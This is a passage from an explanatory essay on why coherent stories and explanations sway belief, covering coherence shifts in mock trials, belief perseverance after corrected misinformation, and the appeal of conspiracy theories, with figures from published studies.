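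Participants first rated similar evidence in harmless settings, such as how likely a confident witness made it that a certain person had brought flowers for a colleague. After giving their verdict on Hans H., they rated the evidence in his case. On average, their ratings moved towards their verdict by 0.42 points on the 11-point scale in the first study (221 people) and by 0.57 points in the second (332 people). They were rating how strongly a fact supports a conclusion, which is closer to a likelihood ratio than what participants rated in Quest v. Smith. Reasonable changes of mind about the facts therefore explain less of the shift here.

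The order of the evidence mattered too. In the first study, 32% of participants convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 40% when it alternated with the evidence for innocence, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, a summary of the published version. That difference was not reliable, but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt did differ reliably. The second study added a group that saw the evidence for innocence first. Among people who judged the case only at the end, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 54% when the incriminating evidence came first, 65% when the order was mixed and 69% when the evidence for innocence came first.

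Evidence seen later had more influence on the verdict, although coherence theories might lead one to expect an early impression to colour whatever follows. Engel and colleagues tried to strengthen the influence of early impressions by asking about half the participants which way they leaned halfway through, but stating a leaning did not commit people to it. After seeing only incriminating evidence, 61% leaned towards a conviction, but only 33% convicted in the end. After seeing only evidence for innocence, 12% leaned towards a conviction, but 58% convicted. The size of the coherence shift did not depend on the order of the evidence. Engel and colleagues accept that coherence-based reasoning could favour either early or late evidence, so their order effect does not test the theory.

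Other studies suggest that people can give up a coherent view when the evidence changes. In *Law and order effects* (2022), 407 law students gave more weight to later evidence when they rated a murder suspect's guilt, although the order of the evidence did not affect how many convicted. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that when people changed their preferred verdict in a complex legal case, their view of the facts changed to match. The tendency to seek coherence seems harder to remove. Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch (2021) concluded that it is unconscious and not easy to correct.

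People underestimated the likelihood that Hans H. was guilty, rather than being carried away by a good story of his guilt. All three averages were at least 30 percentage points below the warranted belief. Most participants in the first study acquitted him, and their ratings of the evidence shifted to support that verdict, which was almost certainly wrong.

### Whether coherence tracks truth

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) proved that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can always satisfy the intuitive principle that, other things being equal, a more coherent set is more likely to be true. The proof assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.

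Their proof compares two pairs of claims. Before anyone reports on them, the probabilities are as follows:

- In pair A, there is a 20% chance that both claims are true, a 70% chance that exactly one is, and a 10% chance that neither is.
- In pair B, these chances are 10%, 10% and 80%.

Independent sources then report that each claim is true. The sources are equally reliable, and all that matters about them is the likelihood ratio of their reports. If there is a chance *a*₀ that both claims are true, *a*₁ that one is false and *a*₂ that both are, and the likelihood ratio is *L*, then the reports make the probability that both are true

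*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁/*L* + *a*₂/*L*²)

| Likelihood ratio of each report | Pair A: both true | Pair B: both true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 85% |
| 2 | 35% | 29% |

Pair B is more probable when the sources are good (first row), and pair A is more probable when they are poor (second row). Whichever pair someone considers more coherent, they have to explain why it is less probable in one of the rows. The result doesn't depend on the definition of coherence.

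Bovens and Hartmann acknowledge that this problem arises for pairs of claims only if one pair starts out more likely to be wholly true, as pair A did. But it can arise for sets of three claims even when they start out equally likely. In their example, two such sets each start with a 5% chance of being wholly true. Good sources raise that to 61% for one set and 65% for the other, while poor sources raise it to 17% and 15%, so the order is reversed again. Bovens and Hartmann think the most likely mistake is the assumption that one can always say which of two sets is more coherent. Giving up that assumption would leave many comparisons intact, but it would rule out using coherence as a general measure of probability.

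The philosopher Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a separate proof. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) summarises the work of Olsson and others as showing that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim. Poston re-examines these results with Thagard's ECHO, because explanatory coherence differs from the measures of coherence that the proofs address.

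Defenders of coherence usually reply with an example about witnesses. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* argues that if the police interview two people separately and both tell the same story, their agreement seems to be good evidence even if neither would be convincing alone. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty, like the sports club's ten keyholders. Suppose each witness names one keyholder, with a 40% chance of naming the thief and about a 6.7% chance of naming each of the other nine. If one witness names the treasurer, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the probability of her guilt from 10% to 40%. A second witness who independently names her raises it to 80%, and a third to 96%.

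The agreement is so informative because mistaken witnesses would usually name different people. It is informative only if each witness has some credibility and they are independent of each other. If all of them picked names at random, the probability would stay at 10% no matter how many agreed on the treasurer. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability stays at 40%.

### Why one author's story is not many witnesses

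A story by one author can contain dozens of claims that support each other, but they don't corroborate the story as dozens of independent witnesses would. Bovens and Hartmann point out that several sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. A story's author chooses each new claim partly because it fits the ones he has already written, so it would fit just as well if the story were false.

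In the first story about the treasurer, the storyteller's guesses about her money and her fear of the audit fitted the facts perfectly, but he would have made guesses that fitted whether or not she was guilty. Their fit therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed the reader's belief about her guilt.

Even true facts can be weaker evidence when a storyteller has selected them to fit a conclusion. Suppose the storyteller went through a hundred facts about the treasurer and passed on the three that suggested theft. How strongly those three count against her depends on how often the same search would turn up three suspicious facts about an innocent person, which may be nearly always. Similarly, if a chatbot would write an equally coherent account of the caretaker's guilt on request, the coherence of its case against the treasurer is no evidence that she is guilty.

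A coherence shift creates a similar problem within one person. By the end of Quest v. Smith, a typical student had several arguments that all pointed the same way, which may be why so many were confident in a case that split them almost evenly. That confidence would be justified if the arguments were independent, but the students had partly brought them into agreement themselves. They were also poor at noticing the change. At the end of the third experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked 63 students to recall their original ratings on the points other than motive. Quest supporters recalled an average of 0.16, compared with an actual average of −0.10, and Smith supporters recalled −0.81, compared with −0.34. Both groups remembered their original ratings as more favourable to their final verdict than they were, so it would have seemed to them that their arguments had agreed before they reached the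 verdict.

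## A warehouse fire: explanations that survive the loss of their evidence

Suppose the committee member admits that he never saw the treasurer at the cash box. His report had raised the reader's warranted belief from 10% to 50%, and it now falls back to 10%. If her actual belief stays at 40%, her error began with a false report, but she is now reading too much into whatever else she knows.

When evidence is withdrawn, people's beliefs should return roughly to where they would have been without it. Researchers can therefore judge those beliefs against a control group that never received the evidence, a standard that most studies of stories lack. Psychologists have found that beliefs often don't return all the way, which they call belief perseverance. When corrected information still affects how people reason about an event, they call it the continued influence effect.

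### Paint and gas in an empty closet

The best-known experiments use a series of short reports about a fire in a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. A police investigator then says the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Other reports describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In a second message, the investigator says the closet had been empty. Readers then answer questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and researchers count the answers that fit carelessly stored paint and gas.

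The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published five experiments of this kind in 1994, after presenting the main results at conferences. They first asked whether corrections fail because readers have already drawn many conclusions from the paint and gas and can't find and revise them all. To test this, Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, varied when 64 students saw the correction. Some saw it near the end, and others saw it immediately after the claim, before any report had mentioned smoke, explosions or fumes. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

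Students gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with paint and gas in the closet if the correction came late, 4.0 if it came immediately, and 1.3 if they had never read the claim. More than 90% of those who saw a correction remembered it. Students corrected immediately had little to revise, so they apparently went back to the paint and gas when they needed to explain the explosions, even though they knew the closet was empty.

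In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested whether the paint and gas came to mind only because the reports had mentioned them. They used another 61 students in three groups. One group read that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. When asked, 80% of this group remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas. The group that read the claim about the closet and then its correction averaged 3.40, and the group that read the claim without a correction averaged 3.88. The information affected people's reasoning when it could explain the fire; remembering it was not enough.

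If so, giving people a different cause should help. In another experiment, with 81 students, some learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and empty drums, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers or references per student.

| What students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
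| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. When students also got a replacement cause, their explanations came close to those of people who had never heard of the paint and gas. But they still referred to the paint and gas almost as often as students who had seen no correction.

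These counts do not measure belief, because a student might mention paint when explaining the fumes without thinking it caused the fire. In the experiment with the shop, only 13% of all students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible, although the reports also gave them a short circuit to blame. Some continued use of the claim is also reasonable. Paper does not explode, so the explosions were still evidence of something like gas cylinders, and an investigator who contradicts himself may be wrong the second time. But the control group in the 1992 experiment read about the same explosions and gave only about a third as many answers of this kind. The investigator's change of mind could justify some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

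### Two invented firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, withdrew the evidence more completely and measured beliefs more directly. Students at Stanford read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. Some students wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told them that both men were fictitious and that the details had been assigned at random.

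Finally, the students estimated what percentage of successful firefighters' choices are risky, and then did the same for unsuccessful firefighters. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, in percentage points, for the 60 students in the second of two experiments. A positive number means a student expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

| | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
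|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cases were invented, no explanation | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| No explanation, then told | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Among students who had written an explanation, the two columns still differed by 74 points after the students learned that the cases were invented, when the columns should have matched. As with the reordered trial evidence, the two averages cannot both be right, so at least one was wrong by 37 points or more. Beliefs also survived among students who had not written anything, but less strongly. The extra effect of writing an explanation was reliable when Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others, but not on this measure alone.

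The other experiment had a control group of ten students who weren't told how the two men had turned out. They expected successful firefighters to make more risky choices than unsuccessful ones, by an average of 25.5 points. Other students read about the two men, explained the link and then learned that the cases were invented. They averaged 36.0 points if the cases had favoured risk-taking and −1.3 if they had favoured caution. If the control group's average is a fair guide to what these students would otherwise have believed, the invented cases had still shifted their beliefs by about 10 points towards risk-taking or 27 points towards caution.

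In interviews afterwards, all the students could accurately describe what the researchers had told them, and none doubted it. But they thought that the link they had seen was the true one and that the invented cases were irrelevant. One student, whose cases had favoured risk-taking, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Students often explained the link by imagining a scene. In one, a brave firefighter runs into a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. In another, a careful firefighter weighs the danger while a reckless one puts everybody at risk. Neither scene depends on the two men in the cases, so both remained just as plausible when the men turned out to be fictitious. In the experiment where everyone wrote an explanation, students who gave a general reason of this kind kept more of their belief than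 those who only restated the cases. The other experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable.

Anderson and colleagues accept that some persistence can be reasonable, because even an invented case may draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of genuine evidence. But the students found it easy to explain whichever link they were given, so being able to explain it was no evidence that it was real.

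### How explaining something makes it seem more likely

Explaining an event can raise people's confidence in it even when they have been given no evidence, true or false. In a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues, people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew that these events were hypothetical but still came to think them more likely.

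*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argued that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, they consider only how probable the evidence is if the possibility is true, and neglect both how probable the evidence is if it is false and the prior.

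Other researchers put more weight on memory. They argue that people judge a claim by the arguments that come to mind, and that explaining the claim makes the arguments on one side easier to recall. Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, used the firefighter example again and had students give their opinions, then explain both possible links in writing. As predicted, the students' beliefs depended on which side's causal arguments came to mind more readily. Both accounts imply that people go wrong because they lack a competing explanation when they judge.

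An explanation can outlast its evidence in two ways. The firefighter scenes seemed plausible on their own, so students could go on believing them without the cases. The paint and gas were the only thing in the reports that readily explained the explosions, so rejecting them left a gap in the account. Similarly, in Thagard's ECHO program, a hypothesis that loses one piece of evidence still gets support from every other fact it explains.

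### Arguing for another outcome

A replacement cause gives people another explanation. They can also produce a competing explanation themselves, which Anderson and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy in 1980. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. This suggests that asking people to consider the opposite does more than signal what the experimenter wants.

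Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether a second explanation has to be the opposite of the first to counter its effect. They gave 307 students evidence about two firefighters that favoured neither risk-taking nor caution. Students who explained nothing estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.32 on average. Those who explained why it might be positive put it at 0.65, and those who explained why it might be negative put it at −0.17. Explaining any two of the three possibilities (a positive link, a negative link or none), in either order, removed the effect, with average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33.

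In a study of a fictional football match, even explaining two versions of the same result, such as a narrow win and a convincing win by one team, helped. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they thought, so they start to consider other possibilities too.

The remedy fails when the alternative is implausible. In 1993, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans to estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division. Most first had to explain why the Expos might win, and some then had to explain why another team might.

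| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Fans expected the Marlins, a new team, to finish last, and arguing for them barely lowered the estimate for the Expos. Niedermeier found something similar in four mock-jury experiments about a bus company sued for killing a dog. Participants generally ruled against the company less often when they could easily imagine another explanation for the death. A weak alternative may therefore give a false sense that someone has considered the other side.

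Even a plausible alternative only returns people to what they would have believed without the exercise, and that belief may be wrong. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, but on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If the Phillies had at least as good a chance, the two teams together would have at least 92%, leaving at most 8% for the other five.

A replacement cause may work because it fills the gap, whether or not it is true. Johnson and Seifert gave readers some evidence of arson, so their experiment does not show whether a baseless accusation would have displaced the paint and gas explanation equally well. If it would, a persuader could use the same technique to replace a true explanation with a false one.

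*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) found that a warning explaining the effect in advance made people rely less on retracted information, but did not stop them entirely. A precise correction can do better when the falsehood is a detail rather than a cause. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) exposed people to false details about a video they had watched. After an ordinary debriefing, some still endorsed the details a week later. In a second study, with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false information eliminated the effect.

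### How large the effect looks now

Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For Johnson and Seifert's first 1994 experiment, *d* was about 1.5, which is very large for psychology. Later studies suggest that the usual effect is much smaller.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the arson experiment online with 78 people. This time, the correction alone clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. Adding a replacement cause did not clearly reduce them further, but the two groups compared had only 21 and 25 people, too few to tell whether it helps.

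In two more of their experiments, the control group read only a denial, not the original claim. The denial mentioned the paint and gas the closet had "reportedly" contained, and this group referred to them as often as people who read both the claim and the denial. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign of continued influence, since a denial can itself put an idea into people's heads. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, object that the correction may have worked. In their replication with 44 French speakers, people who read the claim and its correction drew more inferences from the paint and gas than people who read neither. A sample of that size can reliably detect only a large effect, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

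Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the effect's size. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrected misinformation still had a tiny effect on average (a correlation of 0.05, or a *d* of about 0.1). An earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies with 23,604 people, described in PsyPost (2018), found that corrections had a moderate effect.

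A 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation by Chan and Albarracín had a more pessimistic result, with an average effect of corrections of *d* = 0.11 and a margin of error that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In a published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain that they combined several kinds of study, including work on debunking, belief perseverance and continued influence. Combining them makes the average hard to interpret, because a correction can lower a belief a lot and still leave it above its level among people who never heard the claim.

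These results suggest that a clear correction usually removes most of a false claim's influence, and in a later experiment a corrective conversation with an AI reversed newly formed conspiracy beliefs. But a small average effect can hide large effects in particular cases. In the warehouse reports, one false claim was the best explanation for almost everything else, whereas many of the claims that researchers correct are isolated facts. A correction is most likely to only partly work when the false claim explains other things that people still believe, which is also when a plausible replacement explanation can help most.

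## Conspiracy theories: what makes an explanation satisfying

A conspiracy theory can be hard to correct because it explains many things at once. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines one as an explanation of a historical event in which a small group, acting in secret, plays a significant causal part. Some theories that fit this definition are true, including the one about President Nixon and Watergate. Keeley, a philosopher, wanted to know what is wrong with the others. They typically contradict an official account, give the conspirators sinister aims and connect seemingly unrelated events. The Watergate theory also did these things, and Keeley concludes that no checklist can separate the good theories from the bad ones in advance.

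A conspiracy theorist's main tool is what Keeley calls errant data. These are data that the official account doesn't explain, or that would contradict it if true.

### The Oklahoma City bombing

In April 1995, a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. A little over an hour later, a state trooper stopped Timothy McVeigh in a car without number plates and arrested him for carrying a loaded gun. Prosecutors argued that McVeigh and Terry Nichols had bombed the building in revenge for a federal raid on a religious sect at Waco, Texas. A third man, Michael Fortier, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and testified against them. A jury convicted McVeigh of murder.

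The writer Jim Keith listed eleven oddities in McVeigh's behaviour. For example, McVeigh gave a motel his real name, fled in a car that was bound to attract the police, and let a trooper disarm him. Keith added that no staff of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms were in the building when the bomb went off, that nobody ever caught a second suspect shown in the first police sketches, and that early news reports said the Bureau had received a warning.

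One popular theory accounts for all of this. In this theory, the bureau had botched the Waco raid and wanted to repair its reputation, so it watched a group of bombers and planned to arrest them at the last moment. It lost track of them, the bomb went off, and the bureau then framed McVeigh, who had supposedly helped build the bomb without knowing the plan.

This theory explains a string of puzzling facts by a single hidden cause, and it traces each fact to what somebody knew or wanted. It holds that the bureau's staff stayed away because they knew about the plot, that the second suspect vanished because he was the bureau's informer, and that McVeigh drove without plates because he did not know he had anything to run from. The theory also covers what the official account explains, since it still includes a bomb and a group of extremists who planted it. Keeley thinks this unity is the main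 attraction of conspiracy theories, and scientists value it in their own theories too.

He also thinks that people put too much weight on errant data. Even the best theory should not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false. Early news reports of a disaster, for instance, often contain mistakes. Any large investigation also leaves loose ends, so a writer who looks for oddities will find some whether or not there was a conspiracy.

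The theory also needs many assumptions. The bureau must have been watching the group, lost track of it, decided to frame McVeigh and kept everyone involved quiet. If each of these had a 30% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. For the theory to be as likely as not, the errant data would have to be about 120 times as probable if it were true as if it were false.

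1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) disputes that conspiracy theories explain more than their rivals, because conspiracy theories usually have errant data of their own. For example, the theory about the bureau does not easily explain Fortier's testimony.

### When missing evidence counts against a theory

Believers often treat evidence against a conspiracy as a sign of how badly someone wants to hide it. Keeley partly defends them because conspirators may deliberately avoid detection, unlike neutrinos, which are just hard to detect. Nixon obstructed the people investigating him, and they might never have uncovered Watergate if they had dropped the theory as soon as the evidence ran out.

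But Keeley goes too far when he writes that a lack of evidence ought to count in a conspiracy theory's favour. If finding a leaked memo would make the conspiracy more probable, looking for one and failing must make it less probable, at least slightly. Suppose a conspiracy starts with a probability of 10%, and the conspirators are so careful that any one investigation has only a 5% chance of exposing them. One failed investigation lowers the probability to about 9.5%, and twenty independent ones lower it to about 4%.

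A believer can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the investigators are part of the plot. In Keeley's view, such theories finally go wrong at this step. A conspiracy of a few agents grows to include the FBI, and then the reporters who must have noticed something. Each addition makes it harder to believe that nobody has talked. It also removes another source the believer could learn from, and most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, which requires a deception so vast that a person who accepted it would have no reason to trust any other history.

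### One cause or two

A single hidden cause may appeal to people partly because they generally prefer explanations with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. That choice is sensible because having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

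In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two diseases. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both of the other two (268 × 280 ÷ 750), so the pair is about twice as likely as the single disease. Two thirds of the students still chose the single disease. In a third experiment, another 108 students saw samples of healthy and sick aliens on a screen instead of reading the numbers. The table shows the share who chose the single disease in the versions that both experiments used.

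| Probability of the pair compared with the single disease | Read the numbers | Saw the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly higher | 89% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as high | 39% | 41% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 or 27 people. Across all versions of the second experiment, Lombrozo calculated that two causes had to be about four times as probable as a single cause before half the students would choose them, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6.

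Lombrozo had asked for the most satisfying explanation, which need not be the most probable. But when she asked 24 students for the most likely one, 46% still chose the single disease, in a version where the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable. Another 24 students read that 73 aliens had both diseases in the pair, so they didn't have to do the multiplication themselves, and only 17% of them chose the single disease.

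Students who chose the less probable explanation also remembered the evidence less accurately. In the third experiment, fewer than 7% of the aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms. In the version where the pair was ten times as probable, students who chose the single disease estimated that 29% had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 10%. In the version where the pair was twice as probable, the estimates were 19% and 8%. This looks like the coherence shift in Quest v. Smith. But the students picked their own explanations, so some may have misjudged the numbers first and chosen accordingly. Lombrozo thinks this less likely, because the overestimates appeared only where the single disease was clearly the less probable explanation.

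The preference for simple explanations depends on how causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when one or two causes had to explain two independent effects. It was modest when they explained a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a single hidden cause should appeal most to someone who, like Keith, already has a list of separate oddities to explain.

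None of these experiments involved a conspiracy, and conspiracy theories are simple only in that they have few root causes. The theory about the bureau has one root cause but requires many assumptions. Someone who counts causes, as Lombrozo's students apparently did, may find it simpler than a collection of mistakes and coincidences, even if it is much less probable.

Secrecy may add to the appeal of a conspiracy theory. According to Marsh and Kleinberg's *Go Big or Go Hoax*, people like explanations that account for many things they have seen without implying many others they haven't seen. A large plot ought to leave documents and witnesses, but a cover-up explains why none have appeared.

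### Big causes for big events

People may also expect a major event to have a major cause, which would make a lone gunman seem an inadequate explanation for a president's death. In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella gave 64 people one of four versions of a report about an attack on a fictional president. Participants endorsed a conspiracy more often when the president died than when he survived, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Proportionality Bias*.

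A small difference of this kind could be reasonable. If organised plotters succeed more often than lone attackers, a death is weak evidence of a plot. But whether a bullet kills depends largely on luck, so a death should barely change the odds of a plot.

Later tests had conflicting results. Brotherton (2013) predicted that the same bias would affect how people explained new events, but his data did not support this. Dore's *Conspiracy theories* describes two experiments, based on a model by the psychologist Andy Vonasch, in which people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about invented major events if the official cause was small, because they found that cause hard to believe. This suggests that the mismatch between an event and its official explanation matters more than the event's size, and that a conspiracy theory gains support when the official explanation is unsatisfying.

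### Clarity as a reason to stop looking

A satisfying explanation may also keep people from looking for a better one. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that they often rely on how clear a matter feels, and stop investigating once everything seems to make sense. For example, someone who thinks a treasurer bought her new car with stolen money may not ask whether an aunt left her some.

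This habit saves effort, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The philosopher Nguyen describes how a manipulator could produce that feeling deliberately. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, sort new cases quickly, explain new events and pass the explanation on. The manipulator therefore designs a set of ideas that makes all of this easy, with a few simple categories and a ready-made way to connect any two events.

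A manipulator has two advantages over an honest thinker. He can make his ideas more appealing without worrying whether they fit the facts, and they only have to hold up until people stop checking. A chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory could have both advantages. Manipulation works best on subjects where mistakes are hard to see. A bad theory of bridge-building makes bridges fall down, but most people have no comparable test for a theory about why climate scientists agree.

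Nguyen's main example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Jamieson and Joseph Cappella to describe a world view in which nearly every political dispute is part of a struggle between Limbaugh's followers and a malevolent enemy. This world view immediately explains why apparently sincere people disagree about morals, which is otherwise hard to explain. Nguyen also cites a film-maker who believes the Earth is flat and told CNN that life and the universe had become "more manageable".

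The evidence supports only part of this argument. Experiments have shown that people accept a statement more readily when it is easy to process, such as when the font is more legible. This is a reasonable shortcut where most statements are true. Nguyen says the hypothesis that clarity also makes people stop investigating needs more testing. Stopping early also doesn't always produce excess belief, since people can drop a question and remain unsure of the answer. It does so if they take the feeling that nothing is left to explain as evidence that the explanation is true.

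Other philosophers put more of the blame on the believer. Quassim Cassam attributes belief in conspiracy theories to faults of character, such as gullibility. Nguyen replies that people with limited time have to use shortcuts, and that others can exploit even sensible shortcuts. In a later work, Nguyen adds that no human could be invulnerable to such exploitation.

### Dead and alive

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported that belief in one conspiracy theory correlates with belief in another that contradicts it. We would not expect this if conspiracy theories appealed because they make everything fit. Among 137 British students, those who gave more credence to the claim that Princess Diana faked her own death also gave more to the claim that business rivals of her companion's family killed her (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, with 102 students, belief that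 Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his house correlated with belief that he was still alive (0.21).

Wood and colleagues explained this with Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. Both theories about bin Laden cohere with the broader belief that the authorities are hiding something, and that support may outweigh the contradiction between them. Consistent with this, the correlation nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly each student believed in a cover-up.

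Many later writers took the result to mean that conspiracy theorists believe blatant contradictions. van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, pointed out that the same correlation could come from people who believe neither theory. Suppose that 100 people rate two theories about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- 80 believe that she died in an accident and give both theories a 1.
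- 10 think that somebody murdered her. They give murder a 4 and the faked death a 2.
- 10 think that she faked her death. They give the faked death a 4 and murder a 2.

Nobody here agrees with both theories, yet the correlation across all 100 people is 0.52. Among the 20 who reject the official account, it is −1.

In four studies with 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, van Prooijen and colleagues asked about 28 pairs of contradictory theories and whether participants believed the official account. The overall correlation between belief in one theory and belief in its contradictory counterpart was 0.40, which confirms the original finding. The correlation was 0.43 among people who believed the official account and −0.13 among those who rejected it. For pairs in which a person was dead according to one theory and alive according to the other, the correlation among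 those who rejected the official account was −0.25.

Not all the correlations were negative. In the Dutch study, among people who rejected the official account of climate change, those who believed that it exists but has natural causes were more likely to also believe that it does not exist (a correlation of 0.33). Dividing people by whether they accept the official account can also lower the correlation, because those who reject it usually do so in favour of some alternative. But only a small proportion of participants agreed with both theories in a pair, which is more direct evidence against widespread self-contradiction.

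This reading also weakens the evidence for the role of belief in a cover-up. Students who trusted the official account of the raid would have rejected the cover-up along with both theories about bin Laden. Controlling for belief in a cover-up could therefore remove the correlation between the two theories even if nobody believed both.

A person can also take two incompatible theories seriously without being inconsistent. Someone who learns that officials lied about a death might reasonably raise her estimate of the probability of murder by the secret service from 2% to 10%, and of murder by business rivals from 1% to 5%. She contradicts herself only if the probabilities she gives to incompatible accounts add up to more than 100%.

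In *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, Hagen (2018) criticises the related idea that conspiracy theorists have a closed world view in which each theory supports the others. He notes that Sutton and Douglas themselves came to see problems with this idea but did not acknowledge the problem in their own 2012 study.

### Why people believe

Some causal evidence suggests that the need for a satisfying explanation contributes to belief in conspiracies. In the experiments that Dore describes, changing the official cause of an event changed belief in a conspiracy. But the events were invented, so participants had no earlier opinions to defend and no friends who shared their views.

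Another explanation is illusory pattern perception, the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. Gagliardi (2023) reviewed studies of related biases and found that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to be more prone to the conjunction fallacy and to seeing intentions behind events. This evidence is correlational, so a third factor, such as less careful thinking in general, could produce both the biases and the beliefs.

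The evidence here that distrust leads people to believe conspiracy theories is also correlational. Distrust of the authorities may make the theories seem plausible, but Keeley's account of how theories grow suggests that defending a theory can also make people more distrustful. The identity explanation, that people hold these beliefs to show loyalty to a group, has a similar problem. Limbaugh's listeners may have adopted his world view, or they may have tuned in because they already shared it.

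Finally, believers may not have met good evidence against their theory. Two experiments with 2,193 American adults, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), provide causal evidence that meeting it matters. Conversations with an AI that argued against a participant's conspiracy theory substantially reduced belief in it, and the effect shrank greatly only when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and arguments. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that conspiracy beliefs are only expressions of loyalty, or that distrust makes believers unresponsive to evidence.

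It does not show that a lack of evidence made people believe in the first place, since they can give up a belief for reasons unrelated to how they acquired it. But ignorance and the appeal of a good explanation can work together. The theory about the bureau seems to explain everything to a reader who knows Keith's list of oddities but not Fortier's testimony.

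## Investment advice: how far a fitted story can move a belief

The theory about the bureau and the Oklahoma City bombing offered a new interpretation of mostly public facts. Financial advisers often do the same. An investor can look up a fund's past returns, and the adviser tells her what they mean. In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) worked out how far this kind of persuasion can move a belief.

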